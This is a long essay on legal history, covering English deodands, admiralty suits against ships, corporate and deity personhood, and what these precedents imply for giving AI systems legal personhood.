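# Ships, deodands, corporations and Hindu deities as precedents for how law will treat AI

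## What it means for law to treat a thing as a person

Courts and legislatures dealt with nonhuman parties long before computers existed. Under an English rule called the deodand, the Crown could claim a cart or a horse that had killed someone. Admiralty courts, which hear shipping disputes, let creditors sue a ship by name. Legislatures let companies own property and owe debts in their own right, and in India a Hindu deity can own land and go to court over it.

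Lawyers have become interested in these legal devices again because of AI agents, which are AI systems that act towards a goal without step-by-step human direction. An agent can order goods or damage a stranger's property without being specifically told to. Every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter classes AI systems as objects, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025), so a human being or company has to pay for any harm. Some scholars would rather give the system its own legal status, and they usually cite the company, the ship and the deity as evidence that lawmakers can do this.

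### Legal persons

A legal person is anything a legal system treats as able to hold rights or duties of its own. Human beings are natural persons. Other legal persons, such as companies, universities, states and, in India, temple deities, are called juristic persons. *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (Solum 1992) takes this long-standing sense of "person" from the American jurist John Chipman Gray, who defined a person in law as "a subject of legal rights and duties".

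Being human has not always been enough to make someone a full legal person. Under the common-law doctrine of coverture, a wife's legal status largely merged into her husband's, and slaveholding states treated enslaved people as property. It is also hard to say how many rights or duties make a legal person. In 2014 a New York court refused to recognise a chimpanzee as one, reasoning that chimpanzees cannot bear duties. Taken strictly, that reasoning would exclude babies too. But if one right is enough, many animals are already legal persons, because cruelty laws protect them for their own sake.

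*Legal Personhood* (Kurki 2023) treats personhood as a bundle, much as property lawyers treat ownership. The bundle includes owning property, being a party to contracts, going to court, having protection for one's life and body, and answering for crimes and debts. No single item is essential, and a party with most of them is a person. An adult has the whole bundle. An infant can own a house and can sue over an injury, though only through a representative, and she cannot sign a contract herself or face prosecution. An enslaved person in the American South could make no enforceable contract but could be charged with a crime. The medieval outlaw had lost his rights, but nobody could own him, so he was neither a person nor a thing. Kurki admits that this theory leaves the boundary of personhood vague. The vagueness does little harm when comparing historical devices, since the useful thing to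 know about a ship or a deity is which items it had.

Lawmakers can give a legal person some rights and duties and withhold others. According to Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, a company can typically sue and be sued, make contracts, borrow, own property and be convicted of crimes. But an American company, unlike a human defendant, cannot claim the right against self-incrimination. Ecuador's constitution gives nature rights but no duties. Duties without rights work poorly, because some duties depend on rights. A party that cannot own anything, for example, cannot pay damages.

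*Should Trees Have Standing?* (Stone, 1972) argues that a thing holds rights only if a lawsuit can be brought on its behalf, the court counts the injury to the thing itself, and the money goes to its benefit. Stone's example is a polluted stream. Suppose a factory does $10,000 of damage to the stream each year, while the landowners downstream lose only $3,000. If the law protects the stream only through the landowners' rights, they can sue for their $3,000, but none of it goes to the stream, and the factory may find it cheaper to pay them and keep polluting. If the stream had rights, a guardian could claim the $10,000 on its behalf, and the money could be used to restock the fish.

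### Suing a thing and suing a person

Stone's stream is a claimant, whereas most of the older legal devices make the thing the target of the lawsuit. Lawyers distinguish two kinds of lawsuit here.

Suppose a barge worth $40,000 breaks loose and does $100,000 of damage to a dock. The dock's owner can sue the barge's owner in an action in personam, a lawsuit against a person. If she wins, she can collect the full $100,000 from anything he owns, including his bank account, his house and his other boats (leaving aside statutes that cap what shipowners owe). Or she can sue the barge in an action in rem, a lawsuit against a thing, where the judgment can be paid only out of that thing. A court officer seizes the barge, and anyone with a stake in it may defend it. If the defence fails or nobody turns up, the court sells the barge and the dock's owner gets at most $40,000.

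She gives up $60,000 by suing the barge alone, but she does not have to find its owner, who may live overseas or be impossible to identify. The judgment also binds everyone with an interest in the barge, not only those who took part in the case.

Actions in rem name property as the defendant. In 1828 the United States litigated against 422 Casks of Wine, and in 1941 against a consignment of Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness. Alexander and colleagues warn against reading much into these names. Nobody thought the casks had rights or had done wrong, and the form exists so that a court can dispose of property whose owners are absent or unknown. Stone goes further with ships, writing that they have long had "an independent jural life". His example is the *Malek Adhel*, a ship that the Supreme Court condemned for piracy in 1844 although its owners neither knew of the piracy nor agreed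 to it. Justice Story rejected their plea, quoting an earlier opinion that described such a case as "a proceeding against the vessel for an offense committed by the vessel".

The modest reading, that suing a thing is only a convenient way of reaching its owners, is plainly right for casks of unknown ownership. It fits the *Malek Adhel* less well, because on that reading the owners' innocence should have helped them, and it did not. The judges relied on something more than convenience, even if it was only a figure of speech that they took seriously.

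### Can lawmakers make anything a person?

Many legal scholars think that anything can be a legal person. In *Can Nature Hold Rights?*, Kurki (2022) sets out the two main arguments for this view and rejects both.

The deference argument is that legal persons exist because a legislature or court has declared them, so whatever it declares to be a person is one. The philosopher David Gunkel and the theologian Jordan Wales apply this to AI, arguing that if the competent authority decides a system is a legal person, nothing about the system itself can prevent it from being one.

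In his reply, Kurki argues that there must be some limit on what a statute can make a legal person, because it is hard to see what a statute would even mean if it gave that status to a sip of coffee he took on 26 June 2022. He also distinguishes the judge's task from the theorist's, which scholars tend to confuse. A judge has to work out what a statute requires and apply it, however odd its wording, while a theorist has to explain what the arrangement amounts to and need not repeat the wording. For example, under the German Commercial Code, a merchant who fails to return goods in time counts as having accepted them. He owes the price, but no one has to believe that he actually accepted them. Kurki thinks ships are similar, and he sides with Justice Holmes, who wrote that the law treated them "as if" they were persons.

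The corporate argument is that if companies, which are invisible and intangible, can be persons, then a river can be one too. This doesn't follow on either of the two meanings of "company" that Kurki distinguishes. In his example, a man called Matti sets up a company with himself as its only member, and so acquires a second set of rights and duties that he can act under and sell. If "company" means that set, the example shows only that lawyers can bundle rights and duties together and name the bundle. If it means an organisation of people who hold the rights, the example shows that groups of people can be legal persons, which is less surprising, since groups can have aims and interests.

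This seems to me-free of any trick: the corporate argument does trade on the two meanings, and it fails.

 The deference argument is harder to dismiss, because judges really will enforce whatever a valid statute lays down, and Kurki accepts that they should.

People disagree even more about religious objects, partly because they disagree about what exists. Priests who believe that a sacred rock has a will can sensibly treat it as a person. An outsider who does not share the belief will see duties that the priests owe, and Kurki thinks the outsider may say so without calling the law invalid. Alexander and colleagues similarly think that a court that recognises a Hindu idol as a person is in substance rearranging the rights of the humans who look after it.

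The woman with the broken dock gets her $40,000 under either theory, but the difference matters more when someone cites the ship as a precedent for AI. If ships were only ever "as if" persons, the ship cases show that a court can collect money from a thing, but not that a thing can have a duty and break it. Kurki's doubts about ships and rocks do not settle the question for AI, because he limits legal personhood mainly to sentient beings and groups that act as agents, and leaves AI systems as a possible third case.

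### Two kinds of reason

Even if lawmakers can make an AI system a legal person, they need a reason to do it. Chesterman divides the reasons into instrumental and inherent ones. Legal personhood is instrumentally useful to others because it gives victims someone to sue, or a patent office someone to name as owner. The inherent reason is that the entity deserves recognition because of what it is. He complains that writers mix the two when they argue for AI personhood by comparing AI systems with companies, then illustrate the argument with machines that are almost human, since resemblance to humans has no bearing on usefulness.

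The law treats ships and companies as persons because doing so is useful to people, not for the sake of the ship or company. Deities are harder to classify, since a worshipper may well think the deity is owed its land, while a judge may only want someone to hold the title.

The kind of reason for granting legal personhood also affects how long it lasts. A legislature that creates a company for the public's convenience can abolish it for the same reason, whereas human rights do not depend on convenience. Alexander and colleagues therefore reject the idea that company-style personhood could be a cautious first step toward giving AI something closer to human status. In their view, the two have different sources and one does not lead to the other.

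Chesterman's conclusion has hardly changed in six years. In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), he argues that most states could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. His main worry is that victims would be left to sue a defendant with no assets. If a self-driving car were a separate legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. This is a strong objection to personhood without money behind it, but a weaker one to a scheme that requires capital or insurance. Chesterman himself wants financial security for AI harms, and he would accept companies built around AI systems as long as any limit on liability is transparent.

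### How the comparison reached AI

In a footnote to his 1972 article on trees, Stone remarked that the same analysis might extend to "humanoids, computers, and so forth", but he did not develop the idea. Solum later wrote that, as far as he knew, Stone was the first legal thinker to raise the question of applying it to machines.

The political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig discussed how law should treat robots at a symposium in 1979 and published *Frankenstein Unbound* on the subject in 1981. He mostly discussed what to do about machines that cause harm, and he considered a range of futures, from the robot as property to the robot as a fully responsible party. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) lists the precedents he used as product liability, dangerous animals, slavery, children and adults with diminished capacity. His article received only seven citations before 2007.

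Solum's 1992 essay made the problem concrete for lawyers by asking whether a program could serve as a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. Solum imagined a program that first helps a human trustee, then makes the investment decisions, and finally does the job so well that the person setting up a trust wants to appoint the program and save the fee. He considered the objection that a trustee who invests carelessly must make good the loss, and a program has no assets to pay with. He also discussed Gray's doubt that there is any point in imposing a duty on a thing that cannot understand it. Solum replied that such a duty can serve a purpose, because if a tree were liable for the damage its falling branches cause, somebody would have it trimmed.

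### Five questions for every device

Solum's tree works only if the right human being stands to lose money. The details of each legal device therefore matter more than its name, and five questions identify them.

1. Whom does the proceeding name? It may be the barge, its owner or both, and the choice decides who has to receive notice and who can turn up to argue.

2. Which assets pay? An action in rem stops at the value of the thing, and an action in personam reaches everything the defendant owns. There are arrangements in between. A Roman slave, who was not a legal person, could trade with a fund called the *peculium*, and Chesterman notes that some writers see a model for AI in it.

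3. Who speaks for the non-human party? Streams cannot talk, but as Stone pointed out, neither can companies, states or infants, and lawyers speak for all of them. What varies is who instructs the lawyer, and what happens when that person's interests conflict with the party's own.

4. Whose knowledge and fault count? The owners of the *Malek Adhel* were innocent and lost their ship anyway. Solum's trustee has a duty to take reasonable care, which leaves open whether a court should examine the program's choices, its maker's or those of the person who appointed it.

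5. How does anyone stop the thing or bring it to an end? A court can sell a barge or dissolve a company. Chesterman adds that a fine will deter an AI system only if its programming aims at financial gain, and that regulators can recall a dangerous product or revoke its licence without making it a person first.

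## How deodands forfeited the thing that caused a death

When a horse, cart or boat caused someone's death in England, a jury could declare it a deodand, and the owner then had to give it up or pay its value. Nobody needed to sue the horse or treat it as a legal person. The word comes from the Latin *deo dandum*, "to be given to God", because the king's almoner, the official in charge of royal charity, was supposed to spend the proceeds on pious causes. Many deodands appear in coroners' records from the late thirteenth century, and juries were still imposing them on railway engines in the 1840s, shortly before Parliament abolished them.

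### From the death to the payment

After a sudden or violent death, the coroner, a local officer of the Crown, summoned a jury of local men to decide how the person had died. This hearing, the inquest, was not a trial and had no defendant. Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* describes a medieval London inquest on William Bonefaunt, who had stood "drunk, naked and alone" at the top of a stair to relieve himself and had fallen off head first. The jurors blamed the stair and valued it at sixpence, and one of the sheriffs was responsible for the money.

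The owner often kept the thing by paying its assessed value. Historians disagree about whether he had a right to choose between paying and handing it over. If he could not pay, the township where he lived was liable.

Some owners tried to escape forfeiture. *Carts, Ships, and Trains* (Butler, 2020) describes an earl of Lincoln who fled with his horse in 1285 after learning that it was a deodand. The king pardoned him but made him pay the horse's value of 40 marks, about £27, plus a fine. In 1367 a shipowner called John Sevar left with his ship, which the jury valued at 20 shillings in its absence.

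In principle the money belonged to the Crown, but in many places kings had granted the right to deodands to bishops, abbots, towns and lords of manors, who therefore had an interest in finding them. In 1313 a merchant from Caen sent his servant home with £50 sewn into his shirt. The servant lost his way in the dark and drowned, and the bishop of Ely's bailiffs declared the money a deodand and kept it for the bishop. The merchant complained to the king and got it back, and the king promised to compensate the bishop. Butler treats the finding as a money grab, which it probably was, although a reader of her article pointed out that £50 in silver coin would have weighed about fifty pounds, so the coins could have drowned him.

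The dead person's family had no right to any of the deodand money. They also could not sue for damages, because at common law a claim over an injury ended when the injured person died. In 1808 a court confirmed that a husband could recover nothing for his wife's death in a stagecoach accident. Crimes of the Centuries' *Deodands* (2020) gives two examples from the canal basin in Carlisle. In 1836 a timber-loading machine fell on James Hewitt and killed him, and his wife and ten children got nothing from the deodand on the machine. The next year a two-ton log killed Terence McGrady. The jury imposed a nominal deodand, then the jurors and the coroner took up a collection for his widow.

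A widow could not insist on benefiting from a deodand, but officials sometimes passed one on to the family as a kindness. In 1825 a London hairdresser's widow received £50, the value set on the coach and horses that had run over her husband, and a labourer's widow received £10 for the cask of ginger he had been carrying when he fell down a hole. After the stuntman Robert Cocking died when his parachute failed to open, the Treasury granted the parachute in 1837 to a fund for his widow, though she never collected it. Juries could also bargain. In 1833 one apparently got a shipowner to support John Skinner's widow by threatening him with a deodand.

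The owner had little protection. Lord Campbell, the judge and politician who led the campaign to abolish deodands, complained in Parliament (Hansard, 24 February 1845) that the jury heard the matter without putting the owner on trial. Innocence did not protect the owner either. If a stranger took Campbell's sword without permission and killed someone with it, Campbell would lose the sword.

### Motion, children and stairs

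Lawyers summed up the law in the maxim that everything which moves to cause a death is to be given to God. Campbell told the Lords that if a man climbing onto a stationary wagon slipped from the wheel and died, the owner forfeited only the wheel. If the wagon was moving, the owner forfeited the wagon, the horses and the load. The difference could be large. In 1281 one cart, with its four horses and its cargo of wool and cheese, was worth 50 shillings.

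A ship was a deodand if a man fell from it into fresh water but not if he fell into salt water. A door that fell on someone was exempt because it was part of a building, and a church bell was exempt because a priest had consecrated it. The Lord Chancellor gave his own example of a man thrown from an overturning cart under the wheel of a passing hay wagon, where both owners would lose everything, including the hay.

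If someone died falling from a stationary horse or cart, it could become a deodand, but not if the victim was under fourteen. If the horse or cart was moving, the victim's age made no difference. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century judge whose *Commentaries* set out English law for generations of students, explained the exception by saying that deodand money had once paid for masses for the dead person's soul, and a young child had committed no sins that needed them. This does not explain why age stopped mattering when the horse or cart was moving.

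The legal historian Anna Pervukhin, whose work Kirton-Darling draws on, has a more convincing explanation for the missing deodands in young children's deaths. Most young children who died in accidents died at home, where the pot or the well belonged to their parents, and jurors did not want to punish grieving people. The sixteenth-century writer William Staunford noticed the absence of deodands in the coroners' rolls and described it as a rule, without firm judicial authority. Pervukhin thinks much of deodand law arose this way, with lawyers inventing principles to fit what juries had already done.

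The medieval cases support her, because the juries often seem to have decided first how much the owner should lose. When a fulling mill killed William Wanter in 1377, the jury blamed one moving part, worth three shillings, and the miller kept his mill. In 1386 a ten-year-old German boy had a seizure on a ship in Boston harbour, fell onto some rocks and died. The jury spared the ship and forfeited the rocks, at fourpence. Strictly, the rocks should also have been exempt, since they were fixed to the ground and had not moved, and the boy was under fourteen. In 1378 a manure heap on a Thames wharf collapsed under a man and threw him into the river. The jury blamed the bottom of the heap, which was worth nothing.

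A jury could also forfeit something fixed in place. In 1324 Elena Gubbe fell into the Thames while fetching water, and the jury forfeited the stair at Bonefaunt's wharf, valued at sixpence, but not the jugs she had filled.

Jurors could be harsh as well. In 1336 a drunken seaman called Elias Ide fell while coming down a rope from the masthead. The jury forfeited only the rope, but valued it at ten shillings, more than the price of a decent cow. Butler wonders whether they were punishing the shipmaster for poor supervision. In 1272 William le Cupere climbed into a church belfry to look for pigeons and fell through an opening. The jury similarly forfeited the ladder he had used, and according to the record, the prior was fined for taking it without warrant.

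### Noxal surrender

Deodands grew out of, or at least replaced, an older practice called noxal surrender, in which the owner of an animal, slave or object that had done harm handed it over to the victim or the victim's relatives. In Roman law, an owner whose slave had injured someone could either pay for the damage or give up the slave. If he sold the slave first, the new owner faced the same choice. Under a law of King Alfred from the late ninth century, if a tree killed a man while people were felling timber together, his relatives got the tree and had thirty days to take it away.

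The English called a thing that had killed someone the "bane", or slayer. Hockstad's *Religious Reformation and the Law of Unnatural Death in England* reports the view that the owner gave it up as a ransom to stop the victim's relatives from taking revenge, and that its value had little to do with their loss. Hockstad cannot confidently trace the custom to a foreign source. Roman law had no equivalent for lifeless objects. The Athenians did put stones and pieces of iron on trial for killing people, but there is no evidence that the English copied them.

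By the 1270s the owner was paying the Crown instead of the victim's relatives, and no surviving document explains the change. The historian Geoffrey MacCormack thinks no firm conclusion about the origins of deodands is possible. Another historian, Teresa Sutton, thinks it quite possible that they began as compensation and only gradually became pure forfeiture.

### Why anyone did this

The best-known theory comes from Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, who argued in *The Common Law* (1881) that liability began with the desire for revenge. He thought early people took revenge on whatever had done the harm, whether a slave, an ox or a tree. An owner was liable only because he held the offender, and he could escape liability by surrendering it. Payment began as a way to keep the offender instead. Later lawyers kept the rule, forgot its origin in revenge and found new reasons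 for it. Holmes thought that the king, who supplied the court, had replaced the victim's family in claiming the deodand, and that the Church had then replaced the king. American judges have since cited the deodand as a historical source of their power to confiscate property used in crime, although that link is disputed.

Holmes's theory explains why the owner's innocence was no defence and why he never owed more than the thing was worth. It also helps explain the rule about motion, since a moving cart looks more like a culprit than a parked one. But it fits Alfred's tree much better than the later deodand. An English jury took little revenge on a horse by pricing it, since the owner paid and the horse went back to work. Kirton-Darling contrasts this with the animal trials held on the Continent, where the animal itself was the accused. An English jury decided how someone had died, which might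 or might not involve a deodand, and never charged the horse.

Jacob Finkelstein, a scholar of the ancient Near East, gave a different account in *The Goring Ox*, an article from the early 1970s. *Deodand* (2013) quotes his view that the institution merged biblical and pre-Christian traditions. The biblical part is the rule in Exodus that an ox that gores someone to death must be stoned and its meat not eaten. Finkelstein also stressed that the deodand was one example of a sovereign's claim over the deaths of his subjects, since the Crown could take a forfeiture after every kind of unnatural death, including murder and suicide.

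The argument from sovereignty explains why the king got the money, which Holmes has the most trouble explaining. It also fits the way kings defended their right to deodands. In 1377 the Commons complained that deodands were ruining shipowners and asked the king to abolish them for ships. The king offered relief to individual owners who pleaded for it, "saving always his regality". Butler suspects that he was also protecting his income, and the two motives are hard to separate. The biblical rule about the ox explains deodands less well, because it required the animal to be destroyed and barred the owner from profiting from it, whereas the English usually wanted the horse's value.

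Kirton-Darling cites Sutton and Pervukhin for the more modest explanation that juries used deodands to mark someone's responsibility for a death, considering carelessness and mischief as well as movement. This explains the ten-shilling rope but not the sixpenny stairs, whose owner nobody seems to have blamed. Campbell also insisted that the law had never been meant to punish owners. I think no single theory covers all six centuries, and I see little reason in the records to expect one.

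### Juries against the railways

Deodands became rarer after the Middle Ages, or at least officials paid them less attention, though Sutton found valuable ones in eighteenth-century Yorkshire. The first recorded railway deodand, in April 1833, was small. After three wagons of sand killed a girl named Jane Hazell, the jury imposed £2 on one wagon and its sand. In 1841 the *Monthly Law Magazine* reported that deodands had risen during the previous year to £500, £800 and finally £2,000. Another jury imposed £1,400 on the Stockton and Darlington Railway.

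When Sir George Cayley's steam-carriage ran out of control in Sloane Street and fatally injured the man guiding it, the jury set a £10 deodand "to show that the Jury disapproved" of such vehicles on common roads, The Spectator reported.

The £2,000 deodand followed a collision near Harrow, on the London and Birmingham Railway, in November 1840. Simpson, a driver, ran past a red light at about twenty-five miles an hour and hit an engine standing on the line, killing himself and a man named Dawson. The Spectator of 5 December 1840 printed the evidence and the verdict. Simpson's stoker testified that Simpson had ignored signals before and had once driven over a red board. The jury found that Simpson had murdered Dawson, and imposed the deodand on the engines and tenders. They then read out a list of complaints, including that the directors had kept a reckless driver in their service and had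 issued printed instructions to men who could not read. An agent of the lord of the manor attended the inquest and claimed the money.

The coroner was Thomas Wakley, a radical MP and the founder of *The Lancet*. He expected the company to challenge the finding in the Court of Queen's Bench, the senior common-law court, so he had the document checked by his solicitors, the Attorney General and a leading barrister, who told him that "it would hold water". According to his account in Hansard for 22 July 1846, the judges treated it as almost worse than waste paper.

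Campbell's account of the law explains why courts kept overturning the deodands that juries imposed on companies. A deodand was for accidental deaths. If the jury recorded that a company had been grossly negligent, the death was arguably manslaughter, and the right course was to accuse the person responsible. So the more clearly jurors explained why the company deserved to pay, the easier it was for its lawyers to overturn the deodand. Campbell said the Queen's Bench had quashed such findings almost always for ten years. Meanwhile, prosecutors had begun to bring criminal charges against railway companies themselves.

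The most notorious case came on Christmas Eve 1841. Before dawn, a Great Western goods train left London with about 38 passengers, mostly stonemasons going home. They rode in third-class carriages between the engine and the heavy goods wagons. At Sonning Cutting, near Reading, the train ran into soil that had slipped onto the track. The engine stopped, and the wagons behind crushed the carriages. Eight people died there and a ninth died later in hospital.

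The inquest opened that afternoon and resumed on 28 December, with the company's chairman and its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, present. Local workmen described an earlier slip at the same place. Brunel replied that the fatal slip was new, and that passengers were safest behind the engine because another train might run into the back of theirs. The jury returned a verdict of accidental death, with a deodand of £1,000 on the engine, tender and carriages. It emerged later that the jurors blamed the company for putting the passengers so near the engine and for not keeping a proper watch on the cutting. A second jury, at the inquest on the man who died in hospital, added £100.

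*The Times* reported that friends of the dead would receive £100 each. Robert Palmer, the lord of the manor, who would have received the money, wrote to correct this because he doubted that it would ever reach him. He was right, as a government inspector cleared the company of blame and the court quashed the deodands on technicalities. The Great Western's accounts show no payment to Palmer, although the company paid hospital bills for the injured.

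The Harrow and Sonning juries chose large sums because they were angry. The historian H. Smith suggests that juries had little choice about these sums, because a moving train was plainly a deodand and plainly expensive. Kirton-Darling disagrees, and the evidence supports him. Jane Hazell's jury had valued a single wagon at £2, and medieval jurors knew how to blame a wheel instead of a cart.

### The exchange of 1846

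The court's decisions left bereaved families with no compensation by either route, although people who survived their injuries could sue. Dr Carpue was hurt in an 1841 crash near Haywards Heath that killed his servants. He sued the Brighton railway and won, according to the newspaper report reprinted in Cuckfield Connections' *1842* (2020). Had he died too, nobody could have sued for him. Campbell joked in the Lords that a railway company would be sorry to break the Lord Chancellor's leg but would not care a farthing if it killed him.

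In 1845 Campbell brought in a bill to abolish deodands, alongside Lord Lyttelton's bill to let families sue. He wanted both to pass together because he thought it unsafe to remove the one threat to railway directors without replacing it. Both bills failed that year and returned in 1846. Campbell warned, in Hansard for 24 April 1846, that a single railway company could muster eighty votes in the Commons.

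By then deodands had few defenders. They brought the Crown £700 or £800 a year, and the home secretary called the right trifling because the courts quashed nearly every award. The MP James Stuart Wortley made the strongest case for keeping them, in Hansard for 11 August 1846. He conceded that the law was absurd but called it a cheap and ready way to compensate the poor, who could not afford a lawsuit. The Attorney General answered that a deodand depended on the value of the object, not on the extent of the injury. He added that Parliament could not simply redirect the money to families, because lords of manors would then demand compensation for losing it, whereas they would have no such claim if deodands were abolished. Wortley's motion for a committee of inquiry lost by 51 votes to 6.

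The Deodands Act received royal assent on 18 August 1846 and took effect on 1 September. Its preamble calls the old law "unreasonable and inconvenient". Western Australian Legislation's *Deodands abolition (1846) (Imp)* shows that Western Australia adopted the Act in 1849 and repealed it only in 2014. The Fatal Accidents Act, also known as Lord Campbell's Act, came into force on 26 August 1846. It let the dead person's executor sue a person or company within twelve months, for the benefit of a spouse, parent or child, wherever the victim could have sued if he had lived, according to the text reprinted in the Titanic Inquiry Project's *Limitation of Liability Hearings*.

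Suppose an engine worth £1,500 killed a passenger who earned £60 a year. Under the old law, the jury could impose a deodand of up to £1,500 without proof of fault, and the money went to the lord of the manor. Under the new law, the passenger's widow had to prove negligence. If she succeeded, the jury might award her and the children £600, or ten years of his wages, and all the company's assets could be used to pay it.

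William Pietz, a historian of ideas about fetishes, linked the end of the deodand to this problem of putting a money value on a human life. The debates support him. Lord Brougham mocked the old reasoning that life was too precious to price, because it led the law to price life at nothing. Pietz's explanation works less well for the medieval deodand, which never tried to value the victim. The deodand for the German boy's death was fourpence because the rocks were worth fourpence.

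The new claim was narrower than its supporters had hoped. Campbell expected juries to "read such companies a proper lesson", but judges warned juries against punishing railways and limited damages to financial loss. A writer in one of Charles Dickens's magazines, reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, noted that a niece who had depended entirely on her uncle could claim nothing. Workers' families did worst, because judges held that an employee had accepted the dangers of the job by signing his contract. In 1853 a mines inspector wrote that "all interests are arrayed against the survivors", however gross the neglect behind a husband's death.

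## Suing the ship through maritime liens and arrest

When an English jury declared a ship a deodand, its value went to the Crown or a local lord. Admiralty courts also seized ships, but they gave the money to people with a claim, such as unpaid crew or the owner of a boat the ship had rammed. Deodands no longer exist, but courts around the world still arrest ships. American judges developed the doctrine of personification, which treats the ship itself, and not only its owner, as the wrongdoer or debtor.

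### From the collision to the court sale

Suppose that the *Marta*, a freighter worth $12 million, hits a fishing boat off Virginia because the officer on watch isn't looking. The fishing boat needs $3 million of repairs. At the moment of impact, the fishing boat's owner acquires a maritime lien, a claim that attaches to the *Marta* itself. He does not have to register the lien or tell anyone about it. If the Greek company that owns the *Marta* sells it a month later to a buyer in Singapore, the lien stays with the ship, even if the buyer has never heard of the collision.

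When the *Marta* docks at Norfolk in the autumn, the fishing boat's owner files a sworn complaint in the federal court there, naming the ship as defendant. If the complaint appears to describe a valid lien, the court issues a warrant, and a US marshal boards the ship and takes charge of it. Lawyers call this an arrest. The fishing boat's owner has to advance the cost of guarding the ship. Any owner of the ship has two weeks to come forward and can demand a prompt hearing on whether the arrest was justified.

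The Singapore buyer may argue that the fishing boat caused the collision, or that its owner waited too long to sue. It cannot defend itself by proving that it had nothing to do with the accident. The ship earns nothing while under arrest, so the buyer's insurer will usually promise in writing to pay any judgment up to an agreed sum. If the two sides cannot agree on the sum, the judge sets it at no more than the ship's value or twice the claim, whichever is less. The marshal then releases the *Marta*, and the lien attaches to the insurer's promise instead. If the fishing boat's owner wins, the insurer pays him $3 million. The buyer can try to get the money back from the Greek company, since sellers normally guarantee that a ship is free of liens.

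An owner short of money may leave the ship where it is, and the court then has it auctioned. If the *Marta* sells for $8 million and a bank holds a $9 million mortgage on it, the court first pays the $200,000 cost of keeping the ship, then $300,000 in crew wages, then the $3 million for the fishing boat. The bank gets the remaining $4.5 million and can pursue its borrower for the rest of the debt. The winning bidder takes the ship free of every earlier claim, including the mortgage. No private seller could offer that, because nobody can be sure of having found all the liens.

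### Why this suited trade

A ship's owner was often in another country, and the ship might leave on the next tide. An American whose vessel sank after a collision with a British steamer could try suing in Liverpool, but it was much easier to arrest the steamer in New York. Arresting it also meant he did not have to work out which of the captain, the charterer (a company that hires a ship) and the several part-owners was to blame.

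Liens also helped owners. A captain whose ship lost a mast in a storm might put into a port where nobody knew the owner, with no cash and no quick way to get any. A shipyard would do the repairs on credit because it could arrest the ship later, wherever it turned up. Anderson (2023), in *The Sea Corporation*, quotes an 1824 Supreme Court opinion under which only the captain, and not even the owner, could create this kind of lien, and the newest lien ranked ahead of older ones. This put the creditors who had waited longest at the back of the line, but without the latest repair there might be no ship left for them to arrest.

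The disadvantage of maritime liens is that they are hard to discover. No register lists them all, so even a careful buyer can acquire a ship with a lien on it. A lien is also worth no more than the ship, so a creditor loses his security if the ship sinks in deep water.

### The pilot whom nobody chose

Treating the ship as a person usually makes little difference, because the owner is liable for the crew's negligence anyway. It matters when the owner is neither at fault nor personally liable. The Supreme Court addressed this situation in cases about pilots, the local navigators who board a ship to guide it in or out of port.

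The U.S. Supreme Court's *The China* (1868) concerned a British steamer that sank the brig *Kentucky* just outside the harbour while leaving New York in July 1863. The pilot's gross mismanagement was the only cause. New York law required the captain to take a licensed pilot and gave the first one to offer his services a right to the job.

The steamer's owners argued that nothing could be more unjust than making people pay for what a statute had forced them to do. William Evarts, for the *Kentucky*, replied that faults in navigation belonged to the vessel, however the navigators and owners divided the blame among themselves. He argued that the collision itself created the lien on the ship, and the lawsuit merely enforced it. He added that the victim could collect from the ship, whereas the individuals at fault might be penniless or out of reach.

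Justice Swayne agreed with the owners that the captain had taken the pilot under compulsion, but he ruled against them. He held that the ship's liability came from maritime law, not from the rules about employers and their servants, so it did not depend on whether the pilot was the owners' agent. English judges, by contrast, had held that a ship was liable only if its owners were, and that a compulsory pilot excused both.

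Thirty years later, a compulsory pilot was taking the French steamship *La Bretagne* out of New York when it hit a pier, doing more than $13,000 of damage. The company that owned the ship had taken proper care, and its crew had promptly obeyed the pilot's orders. This time the victim sued the company rather than the ship, and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Homer Ramsdell Transportation Company v. La Compagnie Générale Transatlantique* (1901). An employer is liable for a servant because he chose the servant and can give him orders, but the French company neither chose the pilot nor had the power to direct him. Justice Gray saw no conflict with the earlier case, because there the court had held the vessel liable, and here the claim was against its owner.

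The pier's owner could not have sued the ship instead, because admiralty courts at the time could not hear claims for damage on land, even when a ship had caused it. The owner could only sue the company, in a suit it could not win. If *La Bretagne* had hit a moored boat, the boat's owner could have arrested the liner, and the company would surely have paid $13,000 to get it back. Congress opened the admiralty courts to victims on land in 1948.

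The difference in form between the two cases decided who bore the loss. The owner of the *China* lost money even though it had no personal liability.

### Holmes, a barge and the House of Lords

In *The Common Law*, Holmes used the ship as the best surviving example of his theory about revenge. He called it "the most living of inanimate things", and thought that the odd rules of maritime law made sense only if judges had treated ships as if they had a personality.

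As a Supreme Court justice, Holmes limited the idea that a ship can commit its own wrong. *The Western Maid* (1922) concerned collisions involving ships that the US government was using, at a time when nobody could sue the government over them. After the ships returned to ordinary commercial use, the victims sued the ships. They argued that each ship had committed its own wrong and had carried a lien ever since, though the lien could not be enforced while the government had the ship. Writing for the majority, Holmes answered that the ship's personality was a legal fiction, and that it would be strange if the law had created it for this purpose. The government had done no legal wrong, so there was nothing for a lien to secure. He compared an obligation that nobody can enforce to a ghost. Yet he accepted that the fiction still applied between private parties, so *The China* remained good law.

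In *Continental Grain Co. v. Barge FBL-585* (1960), the fiction complicated a routine request to transfer a case. A barge had sunk at Memphis while taking on soybeans. The grain company sued both the barge and its owner in New Orleans, where the barge then was, and the owner asked to move the case to Memphis. A statute allowed the transfer only if the grain company could have brought the case there originally. It could have sued the owner in Memphis but not the barge, because a court can hear an action in rem only if it can seize the property.

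Justice Black would not let this defeat the transfer. He reasoned that there was really one dispute, between the grain company and the barge's owner, and that the fiction of personification existed to give claimants a convenient court. He noted that critics had called the fiction "archaic" and "atavistic", but the majority did not abolish it, and American courts still apply it.

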